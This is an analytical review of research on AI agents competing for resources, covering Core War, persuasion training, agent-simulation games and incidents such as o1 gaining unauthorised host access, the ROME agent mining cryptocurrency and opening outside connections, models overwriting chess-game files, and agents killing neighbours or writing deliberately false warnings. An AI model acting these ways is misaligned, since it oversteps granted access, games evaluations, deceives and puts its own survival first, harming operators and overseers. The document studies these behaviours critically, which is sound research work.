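In Core War, a programming game from 1984, the contested resource is computer memory. Programs called warriors share it, and each tries to be the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and improve warriors.

The memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and any warrior can read, run or overwrite any cell. A warrior begins with one process, which moves through the memory running instructions, and can create more processes. A process stops if it runs an instruction called DAT, and a warrior is out once all its processes have stopped.

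Human players of Core War have developed several strategies. A replicator copies itself into more of the memory, which is acquisition. A bomber scatters DAT instructions so that a rival's processes will run into them, which is incapacitation. Scanners search for the rival before striking. Core War has no equivalent of the hiders' lock, because no warrior can stop another from overwriting a memory cell.

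Kumar and colleagues had the language model write warriors and then propose changes to them. A simulator scored each new version, and the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type. In the full method, each round produced a champion that had to compete against all previous champions, so the method is also a form of self-play.

A warrior's score depends on who is still running. With N warriors and T time steps,

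F_i = Σ_t (N / T) · (A_i / Σ_j A_j)

where A_i is 1 if warrior i is still running at step t and 0 otherwise. The survivors share a fixed amount at every step, so eliminating a rival leaves more for the rest. For two warriors, the scores are:

| What happens to the rival | Survivor's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| It survives | 1 | 1 |
| It stops halfway through | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| It stops a tenth of the way through | 1.9 | 0.1 |

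The two scores always add up to 2, as they did in Sims's contest over a cube. Kumar and colleagues chose this score to reward warriors for eliminating others as well as for surviving, so bombers evolve under a goal that already includes disabling opponents. A better test of whether denial emerges would reward each warrior only for its own survival, so that bombing would raise its score only if it removed a threat.

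The experiment is more informative about exploration. A warrior that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of these human warriors, although a single evolved program beat or tied with only about 28%. Most random changes to a program break it, so a model that knows something about code makes the search much faster.

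The prompt also helped by explaining the instruction set and including several classic warriors as examples, so the model did not have to invent the basic ideas of the game.

On average, the warriors that scored best ran many processes while using relatively few memory cells. An opponent has to stop every process, so having many makes a warrior harder to eliminate. Wide coverage of the memory helped mainly when a warrior had few processes. Kumar and colleagues treat these averages as a rough guide, since the scores come from contests against different opponents. Still, the averages suggest that controlling more of a contested resource is not always the best way to win.

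Selection acted on the warriors while GPT-4.1 mini's weights stayed the same, so writing thousands of bombers would not have made the model more inclined to sabotage anything afterwards. The study shows that a language model can help a search find hostile programs when the score rewards them, but it doesn't test whether outcome training makes the model itself more hostile.

### Competing for an audience

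El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the weights of two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by training them to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer to a competing message.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom chose one message. The simplest method trained the model to imitate the message that most of them chose and discarded the other. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of the messages.

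El and Zou used a further model to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
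| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Nine of the ten shares rose, but some of the increases are small in absolute terms. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so the rise in Qwen's misrepresentation was from roughly nine pitches to thirteen.

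The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience members. When they used age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but harmful content still increased. Because the study compares the same models before and after training, the prompt can't explain the increase, so training on what wins can apparently weaken a model's compliance with an instruction. For the fourth condition, this suggests that an instruction to behave well may not be enough to suppress a behaviour that training rewards.

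However, the study can't show whether competition teaches models to deny resources to rivals. The audience's choice is a contested resource, because only one message can win. But the model writes its message without seeing its rival's, and it can't delete or delay the rival's message or keep the audience from reading it, so it can win only by writing a more appealing one. El and Zou checked for deception and inflammatory language but not for sabotage, which the set-up made impossible.

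It is also unclear how much competition contributed to the exaggerations. Both messages came from the same model, and the procedure did not require a rival that adapted as the model improved. A model trained on ratings of individual messages might have learned the same exaggerations, which would suggest that they came from the audience's taste rather than from competition.

### Taking computing power when there is no rival

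OpenAI's 2024 report on its reasoning model o1 describes an early case of a language model obtaining access it had not been given. In a cybersecurity exercise, the model had to break into a program and read a secret text, but the program failed to start. The model found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software that managed the test environment. It used this access to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret.

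This was resource acquisition in service of the task. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign but saw elements of power-seeking in it, because o1 had gained additional access when its original route failed. Nobody else needed that access, so this was not resource denial. A single episode is also not enough to tell whether o1 learned the behaviour in outcome training or from the many descriptions of system administration in its training text.

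*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious case involving ROME, an agent that its developers trained with reinforcement learning on software tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal networks and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an ordinary security breach. When they compared the alert times with their training logs, they found the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

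In one episode, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. It also used some of the graphics processors for cryptocurrency mining, which took computing power away from training. According to the developers, no prompt had asked for either behaviour, and the task required neither.

By mining, the agent acquired computing power that the developers needed. But the developers were not its rivals in the task, and it got no reward for slowing its own training. Denial was a side effect of using the processors, much as picking the last apple denies it to everyone else.

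The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" seems too strong for the mining. If mining, unlike ramp locking, did not improve the agent's results, the outcome reward did not systematically reinforce it. The agent may instead have reproduced something from its training text while trying out commands, or mining may have been reinforced by chance because it occurred in successful episodes.

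Two comparisons would help decide between these explanations. If reinforcement learning taught the model to mine, mining should become more frequent as training progresses and be more common in episodes that receive a high reward. If the behaviour came from the pretraining text, the model should sometimes mine in the same environment before any reinforcement learning. The developers say the alerts recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time, which gives little support to a steady increase.

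The incident is therefore better evidence about the exploration condition than about the credit condition. Setting up an outside connection takes a specific sequence of commands that random typing would almost never produce. An agent that has learned from human text can evidently produce such sequences without being asked.

The developers also tried to suppress the behaviour. They created ordinary-looking tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task that tempts the agent to change protected system files. They then produced examples of safe solutions and trained the agent further on them. This training resembles a penalty for locking ramps, except that it shows the agent what to do instead.

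### Winning by changing the game

In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Some reasoning models, including o1-preview, tried to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the file that stored the position. Older models such as GPT-4o did this only after the researchers told them normal play would not work.

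The chess engine is a real rival, at least in the sense that it plays to win. But a model can tamper with the game without denying the engine anything. A model that edits the file to remove the engine's queen takes away something its opponent needs, while one that gives itself a second queen only gains a piece. Either edit can win the game, so counting tampering attempts doesn't show how often models chose denial.

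*Winning at All Cost* (2025), a separate test using tic-tac-toe, gives examples of models' plans. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board so that the model already held two squares in a line and could win by taking the third. Another plan changed the program so that a full board counted as a win for the model. The first plan acquires squares by cheating and the second changes the rule for winning, but neither disables the opponent or locks a square.

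Outcome training seems to explain the chess result, because developers train reasoning models heavily on whether their answers are correct, but a difference in ability might also explain it. GPT-4o evidently understood how to tamper, since it did so after a hint that it could not win by playing normally. The reasoning models may simply have worked out for themselves that they could not win by playing normally.

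The prompt also matters in the tic-tac-toe test. In the study, o3-mini proposed rewriting the board under both a prompt labeled "creative" and one labeled "evil". It therefore proposed cheating even without the "evil" prompt, but a request for creativity may also suggest that the usual rules are negotiable.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, also from 2025, addresses the effect of training more directly. It compares models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. The researchers expected the first group to pursue more instrumental goals, and they report cases in which a model tasked with making money tried to copy itself. Copying is again acquisition, since it gives the model more capacity without taking anything from a competitor. The models compared may also differ in size, training text and safety training, as well as in how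 developers rewarded them.

A cleaner experiment would test one model before and after outcome training, using both a neutral prompt and one that stresses winning. With invented rates of sabotage, the results might look like this:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt that stresses winning |
|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 2% | 20% |
| After outcome training | 6% | 50% |

In this example, training alone adds 4 percentage points, and a prompt that stresses winning adds 18 on its own. If the effects simply added up, a trained model given that prompt would reach 24%. Combining them adds another 26 points, for a total of 50%. A study that used only that prompt would show a rise from 20% to 50% and could easily overstate how often a model behaves this way when nobody is urging it to win.

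Measuring denial would also require an equivalent of the ramp, something that helps the rival but is useless to the model. In a programming contest, this could be a software tool that only the rival's program can use. Researchers could train one copy of the model on contests and another on the same programming tasks without an opponent, then count how often each disables the tool. If only the copy trained on contests did so, its training against rivals would be the likely cause. If both did so equally often, and the model had done so just as often before either kind of training, the text it originally learned from would be a better explanation.

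## How language-model agents treat rivals over scarce resources

Several groups have also put already trained language models into contests over simulated food, energy and paid work. The models' weights stay fixed in these tests, so training can explain only the tendencies a model starts with, and an agent can learn during a game only through its notes and its record of earlier turns. Any systematic difference between two versions of the same test must therefore come from the prompt or the rules.

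In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues had teams of five agents harvest apples from a shared orchard. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) deducted energy from agents for the text they generated and let them regain it by answering questions. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) foraged on a grid, reproduced and left written notes for one another. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a similar grid, where agents could share energy or kill each other for it.

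The researchers did not tell any agent to beat a rival, but they named a hostile action in every simulation:

| Simulation | Goal in the prompt | Hostile action in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | Points from the agent's own apples | Zap a rival, which puts it out of play for 12 steps |
| Paid questions | The agent's own energy, or everyone's total | Sabotage a job so that it pays nothing (one variant only) |
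| Grid with notes | No set objective in most runs | Take energy from a neighbour |
| Grid with killing | None in the contests between agents | Kill a neighbour and take its energy |

Hiders had to learn by trial and error what their lock did, whereas the language-model agents could read about the hostile action before their first move. Most of these tests are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would think of denial on its own.

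### Zapping in a shared orchard

The orchard game most closely matches the older experiments. As in the commons game, apples grow back only near other apples. They also come in five colours and three stages of ripeness, and agents have to discover what each kind is worth by eating it. Each team plays five trials of at most 400 steps on the same map, and every agent rewrites its notes between trials. The agents can't talk to each other.

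An agent that zaps another sends it back to a starting point, where it must wait 12 steps. The prompt includes this rule and the fact that nobody gains or loses points from a zap. As with tagging, the only possible benefit is that the victim picks fewer apples.

Guo and colleagues don't publish how often agents zapped each other, which we would need to know to compare them with the trained agents. They do print the record of one agent, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, 40 steps into its first trial. Its second goal was to zap another agent, and it had done so by step 10, when most of the apples it had seen in the nearest patch were still unpicked. By step 40, two other agents had hit it a total of three times.

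Trained agents in the commons game returned to tagging only after they had learned to strip the orchard. The language model already had a description of how regrowth works, so it may have predicted the shortage. But Guo and colleagues printed this record to illustrate the prompt format, and it may not be typical.

A zap probably helps the shooter less here than a tag did in two-player Gathering. Suppose that every agent would pick h apples per step, and that the other four share equally whatever the victim leaves. The shooter then gains

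12h / 4 = 3h

which is what it would have picked in three steps. If chasing and aiming take longer than that, the zap doesn't pay. If only the shooter and the victim are at a patch, the gain is 12h, so the shooter can afford to spend up to 12 steps on it. The victim's walk back adds a little in both cases.

Guo and colleagues also ran a mixed orchard with five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, the Claude agent noted that agent E was doing most of the damage to the patches and added, "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it."

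There is much better evidence for another form of denial, eating an apple before a rival can. Every team exhausted its orchard, although teams of Claude Opus 5.5 took the longest. After the first trial, one of these agents wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that holding back doesn't help because the others strip the patches anyway. The orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner after that. The others were copies of the same model, so each agent's distrust helped justify the others' distrust.

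Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 13.5 points per trial when playing with copies of itself, while the other seven models averaged between 8.3 and 10.2 with copies of themselves. In the mixed orchard, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the models around it.

Agents can exhaust an orchard without any hostility. Guo and colleagues tested this by telling some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group's total and others to care only about their own score. A copy scored more by being selfish, no matter how many of its teammates cooperated. An agent scored on its own apples therefore has a reason to eat first, even if it is indifferent to its rivals.

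In a companion game, agents could punish free riders by withholding work. Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but anyone can eat them. In the mixed team, two models almost stopped cleaning. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after noticing that one of the others never did, although it scored far less than it had among its own copies.

If Claude's agent had stopped, it would have denied apples to the free riders and probably to itself. In the tests with GPT-6-Luna, a lone cooperator among selfish agents scored more than a selfish agent in a team without cooperators. Similarly, Red doesn't benefit from locking the ladder when it gets enough of the fruit Blue brings up.

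### Sabotage with nothing to gain

Hansen and colleagues used five small models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each call to a model costs energy:

C = 0.015 · T · √S

where T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that it generates and S is its size in billions of parameters. An answer of 1,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 about 30 energy and a model of size 9 about 45. An agent that reaches zero stops acting unless another agent donates energy to it.

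Each simulated day offers 12 multiple-choice questions as jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 energy depending on difficulty. Agents that solve the same job split the reward.

In one variant, an agent could spend 10 energy and its turn for the day to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, a total of four times across five runs of up to 30 days. All four cases came from the competitive setting, in which the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents are rarely willing to harm a competitor if it means giving up a chance to earn energy.

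This is weak evidence of restraint, because a selfish agent had almost nothing to gain from sabotage. Suppose that Red and Blue can each solve any job worth 500, and leave out the cost of generating text:

| Red's action | Red's energy | Blue's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Do a different job from Blue | +500 | +500 |
| Do the same job as Blue | +250 | +250 |
| Sabotage Blue's job | −10 | 0 |

Sabotage is the worst choice for Red. There are 12 jobs for at most five agents, so Blue's work rarely hurts Red, and Red has to skip its own job to spoil Blue's. Red would benefit only later, if Blue ran out of energy and left Red with one fewer competitor. A model that avoided sabotage may have done so simply because it understood the rules.

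The calculation changes if Red's goal is to finish ahead of Blue. Let p_R and p_B be the chances that Red and Blue solve their jobs. If both work on different jobs worth 500, Red's lead changes on average by

500 · (p_R − p_B)

If Red sabotages Blue's job instead, Red's lead falls by 10. Sabotage is therefore better for Red whenever Blue's chance of success is more than 2 percentage points higher than Red's. A weak agent would have good reason to sabotage a strong one if it could guess which job the rival would pick. Hansen and colleagues did not test this kind of goal.

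The researchers also did not combine sabotage with scarcity. Another variant cut the number of jobs from 12 to six a day, but it left out the sabotage action, and six jobs are still more than one for each of the five agents. Even with six jobs, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days in the competitive setting. To match the conditions under which trained agents learned to tag, the researchers would have to allow sabotage and offer perhaps two jobs a day to five agents.

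Changing one line of the prompt had a much larger effect than adding the sabotage action. In the main experiment, no agent in the competitive setting ever donated energy. When the goal was the total energy of all agents, the group's one Gemma model spent 29% of its actions on donations. Almost all donations in the group went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy. The Gemma model ran out in two of the five runs, which had never happened in the competitive setting. The weights were identical in both settings, so the change must come from the instructed goal.

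### Theft when food is plentiful

In Gathering, agents had no reason to tag each other when apples were abundant. *TerraLingua* appears to show the reverse. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, on a 50-by-50 grid. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, dies earlier if its energy runs out, and can take energy from a neighbour. After the runs, the researchers used Claude models to label episodes of aggression, cooperation and other behaviour in the agents' logs.

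Communities of agents received more labels for aggression (0.33), territorial conflict (0.233) and displays of dominance (0.367) when food was abundant than in any other condition. These figures are averages per community, adjusted for community size.

The counts for individual agents only partly support the link between abundant food and aggression. Agents with abundant food averaged 0.093 aggression labels, but the highest figure, 0.12, was for agents with scarce food who could not read each other's notes. The researchers think that shared notes support cooperation by giving agents stable agreements to refer to.

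Agents in the condition with abundant food also had a longer memory of their last 20 steps, while agents in the standard condition saw only one. A longer memory could help an agent remember a theft or defend a boundary. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers report less aggression in another condition that combined the longer memory with scarce food. However, the scarce food was also concentrated in a few places, while the abundant food was spread evenly, so these two conditions differed in both the amount of food and its layout.

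According to the researchers, plentiful food reduced the pressure to survive, and agents began to defend local areas instead of cooperating. This explanation is plausible for the territorial conflicts, but agents may have stolen simply because their neighbours had more food to take.

A thief trying to take 20 energy can take only 5 from a starving neighbour with 5, but the full 20 from a well-fed one with 60. Abundant food can therefore make stealing more valuable, even though it makes removing a rival less valuable. Tagging in the apple games transferred nothing to the shooter, so its only value came from the rival's absence. If this is right, the results do not conflict, because agents steal to gain resources and tag to deny them to a rival.

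Agents also met more often when food was abundant. About 15% of possible pairs interacted, compared with 5% in the condition without readable notes. More meetings mean more opportunities to steal, but the condition with the fewest meetings had the most aggression per agent, so opportunity can't be the main cause in every case.

Another problem is that the counts are per agent, not per step. If well-fed agents lived longer, they had more time to do something that earned a label. Dividing an agent's thefts by the number of steps it spent next to a neighbour would remove both problems.

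Part of the hostility came from the prompt. In most conditions, each agent received randomly drawn personality traits, including scores for dominance and for honesty and humility. The researchers added these two scales partly to offset widely used language models' tendency to cooperate. When an agent with a high dominance score claims a patch of ground, it is following its description. The overall level of aggression is therefore a poor guide to the model's default behaviour. The traits don't explain the difference between scarce and abundant food, however, since agents received them in the same way in both.

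Even with these traits, aggression was rare. Altruistic acts, such as sharing energy, often outnumbered purely individualistic ones. In one early exchange, an agent took 5 energy from a neighbour, which took energy back and warned that it would defend itself. The first agent recorded the mutual theft in a note and went north to avoid further conflict.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami tested a more extreme situation, in which two agents start next to each other with 20 energy each and no food on the grid. Standing still uses 1 energy per step and moving uses 2. An agent that kills the other takes its energy, which lets it survive at most about 20 more steps.

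The researchers told the agent in its prompt that it would die if its energy dropped below zero, but did not instruct it to survive. At every step, the agent could attack a neighbour by entering its name in an optional field. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence | Trials with sharing, original prompt |
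|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the attackers announced what they were doing. One sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

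In these killings, the attacker incapacitated its neighbour to take the energy that neighbour was carrying. The grid had no food, so the killings did not keep a rival away from anything. In a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, where killing could also reduce competition, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked occasionally. GPT-4o agents also shared energy at a high rate there.

Masumori and Ikegami see the results as evidence of a genuine survival instinct. They argue that because GPT-4o attacked less when it was told it was in a game, its attacks under the original prompt were probably not just game-playing. But a model that continues a text in a fitting way would also behave differently in a story about starvation than in a game. We might also expect an agent with a strong drive to survive to keep attacking when a single sentence changes the setting, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

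The number of trials is also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect and the six attacks fell at random among the 12 trials, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

All eight models received the same prompt, so something in how developers built and trained them must explain why GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. Masumori and Ikegami point to the human writing that models learn from, which is full of reasoning about survival. That could explain how models learn that killing for food is an option, but not why only three of the eight did it, since all of them learned from this kind of text.

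The paper also links aggression to larger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original prompt. The pattern also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on outcome training. In Palisade Research's chess test, GPT-4o tampered with the game only after a hint, while some reasoning models did so without one. Here GPT-4o was the most aggressive model. One likely reason is that the chess models had to think of tampering themselves, whereas here GPT-4o saw a field for its target at every step.

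### Hindering rivals in ways the prompt did not list

In the most informative cases, agents hindered a rival without using the hostile action in the prompt. Hansen and colleagues let agents do this through advice. Before choosing their jobs for the day, agents recommended an action to every member of the group, and nobody had to follow the recommendations.

A selfish agent can advise two rivals to take the same job. If both solve a job worth 500, they get 250 each, and the adviser has less competition for the other jobs. Unlike sabotage, this uses only the tokens needed to write the advice, and the adviser can still work that day.

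In the competitive setting, agents sent several rivals to the same job and chose something else for themselves more often than in the cooperative setting. They also sometimes advised rivals to donate energy to them, although those rivals had instructions to maximise their own energy. Hansen and colleagues describe the advice as subtly self-serving.

However, they compare the number of such recommendations, not the rate. Agents in the cooperative setting donated much more, so they may also have recommended donations more often, leaving fewer recommendations that could send two agents to the same job. Small models may also give conflicting advice by mistake. The share of job recommendations that conflict would be a better measure, especially if the researchers also checked whether the adviser then took the best remaining job.

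It is also unclear whether the advice harmed rivals. When Hansen and colleagues removed the discussion from the competitive setting, the number of times agents chose the same job rose 64%, from 12.8 to 21.0 per run. They take this as a sign that agents normally used the advice to avoid choosing the same job. But agents also saved energy by not talking, so the two largest models survived longer. Judging by the average survival times, this alone gave about 50% more pairs of active agents that could choose the same job. Most of the increase may therefore be unrelated to losing the advice.

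*TerraLingua* contains a clearer case. One agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south and suggesting that others go elsewhere. Its written reasoning shows that the warning was deliberately misleading and that it hoped the others would avoid the area, "giving me a clear path". This is like hiding the ladder in the example of the yard with the shed, because a rival that goes south to look will find the food.

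Other agents tried to keep rivals out with written warnings. A note from the fourth step of one run reads, "This area is under my control. trespassers will be dealt with." Neither agent had a lock or a wall, but both could write notes, which stayed in place after their author left. The prompt listed writing notes as an action but did not suggest using them to mislead or threaten anyone.

The false warning suggests more strongly than the thefts do that a language model can come up with resource denial by itself, but it is one example from simulations that can produce thousands of notes. It would be weaker evidence if this agent had a low honesty score, because its prompt would then have described it as an agent that misleads others. The researchers' public data include runs without personality traits, so anyone can check whether agents wrote false warnings there too.
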